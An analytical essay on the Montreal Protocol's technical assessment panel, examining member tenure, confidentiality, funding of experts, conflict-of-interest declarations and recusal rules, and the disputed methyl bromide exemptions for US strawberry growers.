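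Members may serve any number of terms, however, and some have stayed for decades. Marta Pizano, of the Colombian firm Hortitecnia, had served on the methyl bromide committee for at least five years by 2004. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/16* reappointed her as a co-chair of TEAP for four years in 2018, and she still held that post in 2026. Ashley Woodcock, Fabio Polonara and Shiqiu Zhang also received further four-year terms in 2018 and were still on the panel in 2026.

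Their experience is useful. In 2024 TEAP worried about losing people with "key historical knowledge", and said that newcomers needed time to learn how to reach consensus and write the reports. But a committee whose members rarely change may carry old assumptions from one assessment to the next. The methyl bromide figures cannot show which effect was stronger, but they show why the parties wanted to consider the question regularly.

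The parties do not always follow their own rules on membership. The 2012 terms allow TEAP two to four senior experts, who cover subjects that the co-chairs do not. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) lists six senior experts whose terms end in 2026 alone. The limit does little to restrain the parties because they can vote to exceed it. Each extra appointment may have had a good reason, and governments naturally like to see their own experts on the panel.

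### Technical advice with political consequences

Both versions of the terms bar TEAP from taking positions on policy or national plans, so a company engineer cannot use a panel report to argue that a deadline is unfair or to attack a country that has banned the employer's product. This rule also makes it easier for governments to accept the panel's findings, because they know the panel will not judge their performance.

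But the panel can influence policy without recommending any, because governments base deadlines on its findings. An engineer who wanted a later deadline could argue for a more cautious estimate of when the alternatives will be ready, without mentioning the deadline.

The distinction between technical information and policy advice is even less clear for exemptions. When a party asks to keep using methyl bromide, TEAP recommends the request, reports that it is unable to recommend it, or explains that it lacks the information to assess it. To recommend a request, TEAP has to judge whether one country's farmers have a feasible alternative, though this is not general policy advice. TEAP was already making such recommendations in 2003, when its terms mentioned only technical information. The words the parties added in 2012 brought the terms into line with what they had been asking the panel to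 do.

Committees also make suggestions using the phrase "parties may wish to consider". In 2024 the fire committee used this wording to propose that governments discourage one another from destroying halons that could still be purified and reused. It gave technical reasons. Civil aviation, nuclear power plants and the oil and gas industry still rely on halon 1301, and widespread destruction could exhaust the available supply by around 2030, after which users might ask for permission to make more. The advice may well be right, but it also suits those industries, and one of the committee's present co-chairs works for Collins Aerospace, which supplies aircraft makers. A rule against policy advice does not help governments distinguish sound technical advice from advice that happens to help a member's employer.

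The methyl bromide committee used the same wording that year to suggest a tighter control, so the wording does not always favour people who want to keep a chemical. The treaty exempts methyl bromide used to fumigate traded goods for "quarantine and pre-shipment", which amounts to about 9,000 tonnes a year. The committee found that alternatives existed for most pre-shipment uses, and suggested that the parties might limit the exemption to quarantine.

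Governments decide most of what the panel works on. In 2024 TEAP complained that parties kept asking for updates on subjects it had only just covered, apparently to keep a discussion going until they could agree. That year it had to produce three major new reports and respond to five requests for updates, although the technical facts might hardly have changed. A country that wanted to delay a decision could therefore ask for another report, which would leave the experts less time for newer problems.

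In November 2026 the parties reduced some of this load by having the methyl bromide and foams committees report every two years unless the parties needed something sooner, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The parties also agreed to restructure the medical and chemicals committee. A year earlier, an informal group had concluded that the time was not right to reorganise the panel. Less frequent reporting gives the experts more time for each report, but outsiders will have fewer chances to notice that a new alternative is missing.

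### Who sees the drafts and who can object

Members serve as individual experts. They may not represent or take instructions from a government, company or campaign group, no matter who nominated them. The 2012 code of conduct also forbids members from helping any outside interest in its dealings with the panel. The 1996 version forbade such help only when it led to preferential treatment.

An engineer can cite these rules to refuse a manager who wants a particular sentence in the report. The rules have less effect on an engineer who favors the employer's product out of sincere belief.

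Both codes also forbid members to knowingly benefit from non-public information they learn on the panel. This rule is hard to reconcile with the early knowledge that companies gained by lending their engineers. An engineer can avoid passing on a confidential document, but after a week of hearing why a competitor's solvent failed, they can hardly recommend that solvent at work.

Observers may not attend meetings, and only members and people the panel or its committees choose may see the drafts. Any outsider can offer information in advance, and can speak in person if the experts think it necessary. A company without a member can send its test results but cannot hear the committee discuss them, as a competitor with a member can. Members of the public may also comment on reports, and the co-chairs must reply.

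Secrecy prevents lobbyists from watching the meeting and reporting who said what, so an engineer can admit that their employer's product has failed without the admission reaching the trade press. But it also makes slanted drafting harder to detect, because outsiders normally see only the finished version. The 1997 dispute over the methyl bromide report, which came a year after the parties adopted these rules, became public because members complained.

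Because committees work by consensus, a bloc of producers cannot outvote everyone else, but one determined member can hold out for a weaker sentence, and tired colleagues may accept it. The terms require reports to reflect minority views "appropriately", so those colleagues can instead keep the stronger finding and record the disagreement. A right to write that passage themselves would protect dissenters better, but neither version of the terms gives them one.

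TEAP cannot rewrite a committee's conclusions, so a company that loses an argument in a committee cannot get TEAP to reverse the result. For the same reason, TEAP cannot correct a biased report, although its comments can warn the parties. The committee's co-chairs take part in the review as members of TEAP, but the 2012 terms try to keep TEAP's leaders from reviewing reports by committees they also lead.

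### Who can afford to take part

In 2004 the treaty's trust fund budgeted 5,000 dollars per meeting for the travel of each of eleven Article 5 members of the methyl bromide committee. Experts from other countries had to find their own funding, normally from the government, organisation or company they worked for.

The travel money makes the target for Article 5 members achievable and lets an expert from Kenya or Colombia attend without a corporate sponsor. No similar funding helps balance the members from richer countries. A large manufacturer can treat the cost of a seat as a business expense, and a ministry can pay for a civil servant. A retired engineer, a small firm with a rival product or an environmental group may have the right expertise but be unable to afford to attend. The co-chairs can therefore apply the rules on balance only to people whose costs are covered.

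Paying for everyone's travel would not have been very expensive. At 5,000 dollars each, travel for the methyl bromide committee's 27 members from richer countries would have cost about 135,000 dollars per meeting. The parties did pay for most experts, from both rich and poor countries, to attend a special meeting in California in February 2004, but they treated this as an exception.

The problem has since become worse. TEAP reported in 2024 that many experts from richer countries were finding it harder to get travel money, because their employers now met online and saw less reason to pay for flights. Some committees had lost key members, particularly because they lacked support. TEAP asked the parties to consider funding any member who needed it, whatever their country, and linked this to the independence of its reports. The concern is reasonable because, if most employers stop paying, those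 that continue are likely to be the ones with the most to gain from a seat.

Online meetings are cheaper, but TEAP found that they made consensus harder to reach, because new members in particular had little chance to build trust with their colleagues. It considered in-person or hybrid meetings essential. In November 2026 the parties nevertheless decided to hold some technical meetings in person less often.

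## Disclosure of interests and recusal

A company engineer on a committee sees the drafts and joins the discussions that lead to a finding. Colleagues can allow for the engineer's interests only if they know about them, and sometimes they may want the engineer to stay out of a decision. The parties adopted rules on disclosure in 1996, rewrote them in 2006 and added a full recusal procedure in 2012.

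### From a duty to disclose to a recusal procedure

The 1996 rules followed a general review of the panel. After an informal advisory group reported on TEAP's organisation, the parties approved a code of conduct and new terms of reference, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/19*.

The code in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* covered disclosure in one paragraph. Every year, members had to disclose any business or financial interest in ozone-depleting substances, their alternatives or products containing either, if it might raise doubts about their objectivity. They also had to disclose any company funding for their participation. The code did not define a conflict of interest or provide for recusal. TEAP interpreted the code, and members applied it to themselves. Co-chairs could dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, but the member could return with the support of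 one-third of the committee.

Other treaty bodies studied this code. A background paper for the Rotterdam Convention, which governs trade in hazardous chemicals, describes the code and reports that TEAP itself had overall responsibility for carrying it out.

Canada proposed the next revision, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Documents of the 18th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*, the text the parties adopted, gives only a "need to update" the old paragraphs as the reason. A 2004 dispute over a separate disclosure form for the methyl bromide committee probably helped prompt the revision.

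The 2006 text added government interests to the business and financial ones, and listed examples of what members should disclose. It also defined a conflict of interest for the first time, but narrowly, covering only interests that "would influence" the expert's work. A co-chair who wanted a colleague to step back therefore had to suggest that the colleague's shares or job would change their judgment, a claim that most people would resent and nobody could prove.

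The 2006 rules were stronger on publicity. They required TEAP to publish a yearly description of members' interests and any actual or likely conflicts that had arisen. The description had to cover the subject, whether any party was involved and how the panel had resolved the matter.

By 2011 TEAP had drafted guidelines on recusal, and the parties asked it to revise them in light of other bodies' rules. The preamble to the 2012 decision mentions the IPCC's conflict of interest committee and the procedure of the Stockholm Convention's review committee, which assesses long-lasting toxic chemicals. The Stockholm rules, as reproduced by InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, repeat whole phrases from the 1996 ozone code, so the ozone parties were partly drawing on their own earlier wording.

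The preamble to the 2012 decision calls it essential to avoid "even the appearance" of a conflict. The reasonable-person test introduced that year reflects this, so a co-chair can now ask a member to step back without accusing them of anything. Neither the 2012 decision nor the 2006 one cites a case in which a member's interests distorted a report.

But the parties also dropped the requirement for a yearly public account of conflicts. The 2012 terms, which replaced the earlier ones entirely, do not include it.

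### How the 2012 procedure works

Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of the 2012 decision, every member must agree in writing to the guidelines and declare their interests each year. They must report any material change within 30 days. The interests to declare include:

- patents and other ownership of a substance or technology that the panel may consider
- shares or bonds in an organisation with a stake in the work, except through funds whose holdings the member doesn't control
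- jobs, consultancies and directorships, whether paid or unpaid
- paid research and grants on ozone-depleting substances or their alternatives
- advice to a government on significant issues in carrying out the treaty, or work on its important negotiating positions

Members must also declare who pays for their participation. The patents, shares and jobs of a partner or dependant count too.

Advice to governments belongs on the list of interests to disclose because a government can have as much at stake as a company. An expert who helped a ministry plan its case for keeping a chemical in use would have trouble judging that case neutrally, even if they owned no shares in the industry.

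If a declaration raises a concern, the co-chairs first try to settle it with the member. Either side can consult a "conflict resolution advisory body", made up of the president of the bureau of the parties' annual meeting and the co-chairs of the Open-ended Working Group, which prepares the parties' decisions. The advisory body has no regular meetings and no travel budget. Its advice is confidential, and it must promptly tell members when someone has consulted it about them. If the co-chairs and the member still cannot agree, TEAP can ask the head of the Ozone Secretariat to choose an outside mediator with no current ties to the people or issues involved.

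The panel takes a formal decision only if all this fails. A committee's co-chairs can recuse an ordinary member from a defined area of work, and the member can appeal to TEAP. On a literal reading, the recusal then stands only if three-quarters of TEAP supports it. Recusing a member of TEAP, including a committee co-chair, requires the same majority, and that member cannot vote. TEAP had 21 members in 2024, so a recusal would have needed votes from 15 of the other 20, and six could have blocked it.

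TEAP can dismiss a member by a two-thirds vote, or 14 of 21, which is fewer votes than it needs to keep a member out of one discussion. Dismissed members, unlike recused ones, can appeal to the parties, which may justify the difference. The drafters may also have just kept the two-thirds figure from 1996.

Recusal can take three forms. The member may have to stay out of both the discussion and the decision, join the discussion but leave before the decision, or follow some other restriction that seems appropriate. In each case, the member can still answer colleagues' questions. This lets a committee use what an engineer knows without giving the engineer a say in the conclusion. The first panel did something similar in 1989, when it used the CFC producers' forecasts but kept the companies' employees off its committees.

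### An engineer with a patent and a secret

Suppose an engineer at a refrigerant maker sits on the refrigeration committee and holds a patent on a new blend for supermarket freezers. The engineer declares both the job and the patent in January. In March the committee starts work on two chapters, one on finding leaks and one comparing refrigerants for supermarkets.

The engineer can help write the chapter on leaks, since the advice would be much the same for any company's product. But a reasonable person would doubt that a patent holder could rank the blend fairly against carbon dioxide or propane. The co-chairs might have the engineer explain how the blend works and then leave while the others agree on the ranking. If the co-chairs thought the engineer's presence would inhibit criticism, they could also exclude the engineer from the discussion and ask for facts when needed.

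The engineer also knows about an unpublished test in which the blend wore out compressors in a hot climate. The rules do not require the engineer to declare it, because they cover only interests, activities and funding. The code does require members to act in good faith for the best interest of the process, so it would be wrong to stay silent while colleagues praised the blend's reliability. But those colleagues would have no way of knowing that the engineer had withheld anything.

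Now suppose the engineer is also researching an additive to stop the wear, and the employer hopes to patent it. The engineer would normally disclose this project, but even naming it could help a competitor. The confidentiality clause covers such cases by allowing members to withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm commercial confidentiality or future patent rights. The same protection applies to national security and court cases.

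In return, the engineer must declare that they have withheld something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. The co-chairs can't choose a milder restriction. This is sensible because colleagues can't judge an interest they don't know about.

However, the committee then loses the engineer on the subject that the engineer knows best. "Recused" members may answer questions, but the rules do not make clear whether a member who has withheld information may also do so. The declaration would also alert rival companies that something was under development. The engineer therefore has good reason to describe the job in general terms and state that they have withheld nothing.

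### What members declare

The Ozone Secretariat's lists have 42 members, including co-chairs, for the refrigeration committee in November 2026 and 19 for the fire committee in May 2026. Each name comes with a signed declaration. The table sorts the members by main affiliation.

| Main affiliation | Refrigeration | Fire suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Producers of refrigerants or extinguishing agents | 4 | 1 |
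| Gas recyclers | 0 | 1 |
| Makers or installers of equipment | 10 | 6 |
| Firms that use the chemicals or equipment | 1 | 3 |
| Industry bodies | 2 | 0 |
| Consultants and testing firms | 10 | 3 |
| Universities and research institutes | 11 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 2 | 0 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies, including retired officials | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 42 | 19 |

Of the four people from refrigerant producers, one is from Chemours, one is from Orbia and two are from Daikin, which also makes air conditioners. People from companies hold 15 of the 42 seats on the refrigeration committee and 11 of the 19 on the fire committee. One of the 11 is Adam Chattaway, a co-chair. He is listed under Collins Aerospace but declares that he has retired and holds no relevant job.

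Sorting people by employer understates the role of companies. At least nine of the refrigeration committee's 21 consultants, testers and academics mention companies or industry among their clients or research funders. Li Tingxun, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, advises Chinese air-conditioner makers on alternatives to HCFCs and HFCs. Asbjørn Leth Vonsild, an independent consultant, owns about $55,000 of shares in Danfoss, a maker of refrigeration components, and writes that he has "long term contracts with Danfoss, Daikin, and Chemours."

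Yu Bohong, a member of the fire committee, runs Shanghai Waysmos, a maker of extinguishing agents, and declares "patents in manufacturing of hydrofluorocarbons". Daniel Verdonik, a consultant who co-chairs the committee, advises the US government on halon policy. The US government and an industry coalition help pay for his participation. The coalition's recent contributors include Chemours and the Alaskan businesses of BP and ConocoPhillips. Oil and gas companies stand to gain from the committee's 2024 advice against destroying halon. The funding does not make that advice wrong, but delegates who read the declaration can see who might benefit from the advice and ask for the evidence behind it.

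Other declarations are much less informative. Mary Koban of Chemours declares a proprietary interest, but Samuel Yana Motta of Orbia, another producer, declares none, and neither does Stephen Kujak, who directs research on new refrigerants at the equipment maker Trane. All three may have answered honestly, because the form does not make clear whether an employer's patents count as the employee's own interest. The line for Koban's funding source is blank on her posted form, although the rules require members to disclose it.

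Some forms appear rushed. Verdonik's still describes Chemours as a subsidiary of DuPont, which it has not been since 2015, and Tetsuji Okada's includes the instruction "describe your activity". In November 2026, the posted declaration for Yu Chen of Carrier had been expired for eleven months. In March 2026, several declarations in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Members* had also expired, including those of all three TEAP co-chairs. The Secretariat may simply have been slow to update that page, because four of TEAP's senior experts had signed new forms that January, and these appear on the refrigeration list.

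None of the 61 members of the two committees reports withholding information. Some of them develop new refrigerants for a living and must know commercial secrets. They probably see no need to use the confidentiality clause, since they can disclose the interest by giving their job title, without revealing the secrets. If so, the clause offers little protection against the silent engineer in the example.

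Neither committee's declarations mention a recusal or dismissal. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the form has no place to record a recusal and a dismissed member would no longer be on the list. Members and co-chairs may also have settled conflicts informally, as the rules encourage. Since 2012 the rules have not required anyone to tell the public when they do.

### Old jobs, close colleagues and an undefined standard

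The guidelines apply only to current interests and exclude past ones that have expired and "cannot reasonably affect current assessment". This wording leaves some room to argue that a recent interest still matters. The list of interests does not mention pensions, though a retired engineer may depend on one from a former employer. A pending job application counts as an interest, but the mere possibility of applying does not, so a member who hopes to join a refrigerant maker next year does not have to declare it. The code forbids former members to take "improper advantage" of their position, but sets no waiting period before they can take a job with a company whose product they assessed.

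Co-chairs also have to judge their own colleagues. If they want to recuse a member, they still have to work with that person on the rest of the report, and may need their support to reach consensus. Some co-chairs also have similar ties. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members* lists three co-chairs for that committee. One, Takeshi Eriguchi, works for AGC, which makes HCFCs and HFCs, and another, Jianjun Zhang, volunteers for the Chinese fluorine industry's association. Co-chairs with such ties may be very good at spotting a producer's interest, but outsiders could fairly wonder how strictly they would treat it.

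Denmark has nominated Vonsild to co-chair the refrigeration committee. He has long-term contracts with three companies, all of which have staff on the committee. As co-chair, he would help decide whether those members had conflicts of interest. TEAP could recuse him from those decisions, but if he did not agree, it would need a three-quarters vote.

An appeal to TEAP offers some independence from the committee. In March 2026, TEAP's co-chairs were Bella Maranion of the US EPA; Marta Pizano, who consults for the agencies that carry out treaty projects; and Ashley Woodcock, a professor of respiratory medicine. None of them worked for a chemical producer. The advisory body is further removed from the members, but it can only advise. It is made up of people who hold office in the parties' meetings, and the parties also nominate the experts.

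All these people have to apply a standard that the rules barely explain. The guidelines are, in their own words, "principle-based" and give no exhaustive list of conflicts. They set no limit on shareholdings and do not settle whether an employee of a refrigerant maker may help to rank refrigerants. Courts also use the idea of a reasonable person, but they publish judgments, so later courts can see how earlier ones applied it. The ozone panel publishes no decisions on recusal, so outsiders would not know if one committee excluded a patent holder while another let a patent holder draft the key paragraph.

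Other treaties provide more information. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on genetic resources that supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, expert groups are to publish a summary of members' declarations and of any action taken on conflicts. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) gives more detail for a panel that works on methods for carbon credits. The *Conflict of Interest Declaration* for the panel's fourteenth meeting includes each member's statement on the items on that meeting's agenda. An ozone declaration, by contrast, covers a whole year, so a reader usually cannot tell whether the member took part in a particular finding. One of the few exceptions is Carloandrea Malvicino of the carmaker Stellantis, whose declaration mentions writing the chapter on car air conditioning.

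### Why the rules are lenient

The best reason for leniency is that strict rules would exclude the people the committees need. If any current tie to a company barred a member from related work, at least 24 of the refrigeration committee's 42 members would face restrictions. Malvicino would be unable to write about car air conditioning, although few academics would know as much about fitting a new refrigerant into a car that a company has to sell. The governing bureau of the Convention on Biological Diversity can likewise admit experts with potential conflicts, under certain conditions, if an expert group would otherwise lack the expertise it needs.

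A fixed financial limit would also flag the wrong people. Richard Lawton's shares in Cambridge Refrigeration Technology, which tests refrigerants and machinery for paying customers, might exceed any limit the parties chose. Zhang's voluntary work for the fluorine association would fall below it, even though the association's members produce the chemicals under discussion. The open standard lets co-chairs consider how each interest bears on what the committee is deciding.

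The high majority required for recusal protects members from their competitors. If a simple majority were enough, the makers of one family of refrigerants could accuse a rival's engineer of a conflict of interest just as the engineer was about to explain the faults in their product. They might be right about the conflict, since the engineer's employer would gain from the criticism. Requiring a three-quarters majority of TEAP makes this tactic difficult, though it also protects members whom TEAP ought to recuse.

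Confidential advice has a similar justification. A member who is unsure about a consultancy contract is more likely to ask if the question won't become public. Most members are unpaid, and the guidelines aim to encourage "experienced and competent persons" to serve. Investigating every shareholding in detail would discourage some of them, probably starting with independent consultants who have many clients and no legal department.

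These arguments support giving co-chairs discretion and keeping members' questions private, but they are less convincing as reasons to keep the outcomes secret. TEAP could report that a committee had excluded a patent holder from one comparison without publishing the advice behind the decision or any commercial secret. The 2006 rules required a brief account of this kind, and restoring that requirement would give future co-chairs some precedents for judging what a reasonable person would think.

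## Methyl bromide exemptions and members with a stake in them

The methyl bromide committee had a harder job than the committees that dealt with CFCs and halons. At first it did similar work, assessing whether farmers and traders in general could manage without the pesticide. But developed countries had to end production and imports at the start of 2005, except for exempted uses, and from 2003 their governments applied for exemptions. The committee then had to advise on how many tonnes each request justified. If it was too generous to one country, that country's farmers could keep using a chemical that their competitors had given up, whereas too much caution about CFC-113 from the solvents committee would have given every electronics firm the same extra time.

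How well alternatives to methyl bromide worked also varied from place to place. At a hearing in March 2005, James Bair of the North American Millers' Association said that replacing CFCs was an engineering problem, and that the physics of a compressor does not change from year to year, but insects, soils and weather do (House Committee on Agriculture, *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption Process Under the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). Bair spoke for flour mills that wanted to keep using methyl bromide, but he had a point. A trial on a Spanish farm is weak evidence about weeds in Florida, and the people who know most about those weeds tend to work for Florida's growers or for the American government.

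### The test for a critical use

The parties set the test for these exemptions in 1997, in decision IX/6, which the Ozone Secretariat reprinted for delegates in 2004. A use counts as critical only if the government making the request determines that:

- losing methyl bromide would cause a significant market disruption
- users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits their crops and circumstances

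Even then, the country may produce or import methyl bromide for that use only if users have taken every feasible step to reduce use and emissions, existing stocks cannot supply enough, and someone is making an appropriate effort to develop and register alternatives. TEAP and the committee review all these conditions except market disruption, which the government judges itself.

The parties never agreed on what "economically feasible" meant. In 2003 they considered a threshold of 24 dollars per kilogram, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, but could not settle on the figure or even the approach. The committee therefore had to judge whether growers could afford an alternative without an agreed measure.

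Gareau (2008), in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance*, contrasts the methyl bromide test in decision IX/6 with the one for CFCs, which allowed an exemption only if the use was necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Decision IX/6 made the costs to a particular group of users relevant. A member who brought up growers' profits was therefore doing the committee's work, and colleagues could not easily tell when that member had begun to argue the growers' case.

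### A Florida request from filing to vote

Daniel Botts of the Florida Fruit and Vegetable Association gave Congress a detailed account of one of the first exemption requests. His association applied on behalf of growers of tomatoes, strawberries, peppers and aubergines, whose worst problem was a weed called nutsedge.

The EPA invited applications in May 2002. In September the association filed three petitions with more than 5,000 pages of argument and research. Its staff had spent over 800 hours on them, and growers and researchers about 3,000 more. The government then cut the requested amounts by 30 per cent for tomatoes, 40 per cent for strawberries and 50 per cent for peppers and aubergines. It combined the reduced amounts with requests from other states and sent the treaty's secretariat a single national nomination in early 2003.

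The committee considered the nomination in Cape Town that March. According to Botts, it classed most of the American requests as "unable to assess" and wanted more information about local circumstances. Many of the growers' representatives first got to discuss their petitions with committee members in the corridors of a treaty meeting in July. The US sent more data. The committee met again in Brussels in September and issued a second report, but the parties could not agree at their Nairobi meeting in November. After a third round of data and a special meeting in California, the committee recommended nearly everything the US had asked for. The parties approved the exemption for 2005 at an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004, a year and a half after the association had filed.

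The best substitute that Florida's researchers had found was a mixture of pesticides that included the herbicide pebulate. Soon after the association filed its petitions, while the request was still moving through this process, pebulate lost its American registration and growers could no longer use the mixture. A committee member who relied on the original research would have overrated the mixture. The growers were the first to know about the problem and had the most to gain from stressing it.

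People with a stake in the exemptions were judging requests before the committee saw them. William Carey, a forestry researcher at Auburn University, helped file a request for forest nurseries in September 2002. The next month, the EPA asked him to help evaluate requests from other industries. He had spent years testing fumigants, so his advice was probably worth having. But the nurseries' request gave him a reason to want the EPA to apply a generous standard, even if he had no obvious reason to favour tomato growers.

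### The committee's members in June 2004

The Ozone Secretariat listed the committee's 39 members and their employers in June 2004. The table lists the American members separately because the US had asked for more methyl bromide than all other applicants combined.

| Employer | Members | From the US |
|---|---|---|
| Government research bodies | 16 | 2 |
| Government regulatory bodies | 4 | 3 |
| Government aid agency | 1 | 0 |
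| Universities | 5 | 1 |
| Consultancies and self-employed consultants | 8 | 1 |
| Fumigation businesses | 2 | 1 |
| Fumigation industry association | 1 | 0 |
| International organisations | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 39 | 8 |

Companies had far fewer seats on the methyl bromide committee than they have on the refrigeration or fire committees today. The two fumigation businesses with members on it were SCC Products in the US and Igrox in Britain. Akio Tateya came from the Japan Fumigation Technology Association, which is listed as a non-governmental organisation. Fumigators know how much gas a job needs and how much leaks. They earn money by applying methyl bromide, but some may also apply its substitutes, so a phase-out would not necessarily ruin them.

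The consultants' interests are harder to identify because the list does not name their clients. The consultants include Jonathan Banks, the Australian co-chair, and Jim Wells of the American firm Novigen Sciences. A reader cannot tell from the list whether a consultant worked for a maker of methyl bromide or for organic farmers.

Governments had the most visible interests. Five of the eight Americans worked for the EPA or the US Department of Agriculture, the two agencies that did the technical work on the American nomination. Even if these five owned no shares and took no money from companies, their employer wanted the committee to approve its request. France and Spain also asked for exemptions, and each had a government employee on the committee.

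Several groups with a stake in the outcome had nobody on the list. No member worked for a manufacturer of methyl bromide, although the parties had never barred such people. None worked for a maker of a rival product, such as Dow AgroSciences, or for a farm, a growers' association or an environmental group. According to the committee's guidelines, its selection process had "already eliminated many obvious conflict of interest situations", so the absence of manufacturers may have been deliberate.

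This removed a check that had worked well for solvents, where user firms such as Northern Telecom could show that other methods worked. The nearest equivalent for methyl bromide was a farmer who had already stopped using it, such as Vanessa Bogenholm, a Californian strawberry grower. She told the extraordinary meeting in March 2004 that growers had known for years that the phase-out was coming and should have run trials on whole fields instead of small plots. Gareau, who was in the room, reports that no delegate responded. If she had been on the committee, Bogenholm could have made this point to the people writing the recommendation.

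The government researchers partly filled this gap, since some presumably worked on alternatives. But the parties must have seen a weakness, because in November 2004 they told the committee to prefer candidates who had put more than one alternative into practice. They also asked for expertise in agricultural economics.

### A separate declaration for each request

Besides the general declaration that all panel members made, the committee had its own form for exemption requests. A member wrote down the number of each request in which they had an interest, described the interest and chose one of 13 codes. The co-chairs checked the code and recorded one of three actions:

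- A: the member leaves the room and takes no part.
- B: the member stays but speaks only to answer technical questions, and has no part in the decision.
- C: the member takes part fully.

The codes distinguish between similar ties. One covers an applicant's employees who helped with the request, and another covers employees who had nothing to do with it and did not expect the decision to affect them. Researchers have different codes depending on whether an interested party or an independent body paid for their work. Members who work for a company promoting an alternative also have different codes depending on whether they are involved in promoting it.

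This form was in some ways better than today's yearly declarations, because it linked each interest to a particular decision and recorded what the co-chairs did. Two members with the same interest should also have received the same treatment, but outsiders could not check this because the co-chairs kept the completed forms.

The form was weakest on members' ties to governments. A member who had helped develop a nomination had to stay out of all discussion of it, but one who worked for the authority that forwarded it, and had no other connection with it, could take part fully. An EPA scientist could therefore help decide on the American request to use methyl bromide on strawberries if colleagues at the agency had written it without the scientist's help. Citizens of the applicant country could also take part fully and did not have to declare their nationality.

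The form's codes also fit fumigators poorly, because none mentions companies that make, sell or apply methyl bromide. A fumigator who expected work from an exemption would have had to use a general code for people who would receive "any other direct benefit". The form's example of such a benefit is income from a patent.

### Four governments try to rewrite the form

In March 2004 the parties ordered a review of how the committee worked, including its disclosure form. UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues before the ad hoc working group* (2004) sets out the changes that four governments proposed that summer.

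Australia wanted to restrict anyone who worked for the applicant's government to answering questions. It also wanted the form to refer to the whole government, not just the authority that forwarded the nomination, so that an Agriculture Department scientist could no longer argue that another agency had sent it.

Poland made the same point about government employees. It also wanted to restrict citizens of the applicant country, particularly those who worked for another part of the same government.

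Canada proposed asking members about their own and their partners' financial interests, and about any interest in developing national positions. It also drafted a new procedure, under which members would declare their own commercial ties and those of their part of an employer's organisation. Only the annual meeting of the parties could suspend a member. Since the committee finished its advice before that meeting, a suspension would have come too late to affect that year's requests.

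The United States wanted to limit two more groups of members to answering questions. The first was members who worked for any interest that an exemption might harm. The form already had codes for companies promoting alternatives, but this wording was broad enough to include competing growers. It reflects the American suspicion that some members would benefit if an exemption were refused. The second group was members who advised their governments on negotiating positions about these exemptions, which could have included American officials.

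The Australian and Polish proposals would have dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest on the committee, but they would also have deprived the committee of expertise. Under Poland's rule, all eight Americans would have had to stay silent on the largest and most complicated requests unless a colleague asked them a question. The US already complained that members from elsewhere misunderstood its farming. For solvents, an engineer from a rival firm could often supply the same knowledge as the engineer with the conflict. But no other country had California's pesticide rules or Florida's combination of soil and weeds, so excluding members because of their government would often have excluded the best-informed person.

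The parties did not choose between these proposals. In Prague that November, they adopted new working procedures for the committee, which appear in UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*. On conflicts of interest, the text states only that members should declare their interests on a form the parties had yet to agree on, and that the subject needed "further deliberations". It does not specify whether the committee should keep using its own form in the meantime. The parties next rewrote the disclosure rules in 2006, for the whole panel.

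### The American request for strawberries

By the time governments were arguing about the form, many of them had already lost confidence in the committee because of how it had handled the American strawberry industry's request for methyl bromide. The industry wanted almost 2,500 tonnes to treat strawberry fields in 2005. In July 2003 the committee recommended none of it, though it supported 55 tonnes for growing young plants in nurseries. Banks told delegates that growers could use much less methyl bromide by mixing it with more chloropicrin, another fumigant, and that some applicants had not tried this.

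The committee also had evidence from developing countries, where the treaty's fund had paid for 232 projects. The completed trials had found an effective alternative to methyl bromide for every crop and situation except ginseng with root rot and fresh dates with a high moisture content. The US answered that climate and soil varied, and that California restricted some substitutes. Chile's delegate objected that methyl bromide would then count as critical for a crop in rich countries but not for the same crop in developing ones.

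At the Nairobi meeting in November, an American delegate warned that refusing the request "could shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported international agreements. Gareau says in *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance?* (2017) that the US "all but threatened" to leave the treaty. The delegate's recorded words do not mention leaving, but other governments had reason to take them as a threat to do so.

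In Montreal in March 2004, Rodger Wasson, president of the California Strawberry Commission, told the parties that his industry of about 600 growers could not change so quickly. Banks then said the committee was sympathetic, because an industry cannot convert in a single season even when alternatives exist, and recommended that the parties grant the request. The European Union's delegate protested that other applicants had nobody there to argue for more, and compared the process to "some kind of auction system". Some committee members told Gareau privately that the process was unfair to developing countries, which had worked hard on alternatives.

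Gareau interprets the episode as protectionism. In his view, the US wanted to shield California from cheaper foreign strawberries, especially from China, but could not say so in a treaty meeting. It argued instead that alternatives were not feasible under Californian conditions, and it was powerful enough to get other countries to accept these local claims over the committee's international evidence.

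The growers' testimony supports part of this. Wasson complained to Congress about Chinese strawberries and pointed out that China had ten more years to use methyl bromide. Michelle Castellano, whose family business grew cut flowers near San Diego, feared losing the industry to Mexico. But growers who fear competitors may still be right that a substitute works badly on a steep hillside.

The dates complicate Gareau's account of the reversal. According to Botts, the committee received more data and then recommended most of the American nomination in its written report of 14 February 2004, more than five weeks before Wasson spoke. He also says that most of the earlier decisions had been "unable to assess", not refusals. If so, new information could explain much of the change, but not all of it, because the European delegate was objecting to extra tonnage that Banks supported at the meeting itself.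 The February report also came after the American warning in Nairobi, so the committee could have been responding to the data, the warning or both.

Gareau describes pressure from a government and an industry outside the committee, and a committee that, in Banks's words, "deferred to the expertise of the nominating parties". He does not claim that the committee's American members engineered the reversal. Better disclosure by members would not have prevented the pressure or the deference.

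### Presumptions the committee did not state

The American government and growers, for their part, complained that they could not tell why the technical committee cut their requests. Claudia McMurray, a senior State Department official, told the House Committee on Agriculture that reading a recommendation should not be like dealing with "a giant black box". She said her colleagues had often been unable to work out the basis for the technical committee's conclusions, and that when they did, they usually found it had misunderstood their data.

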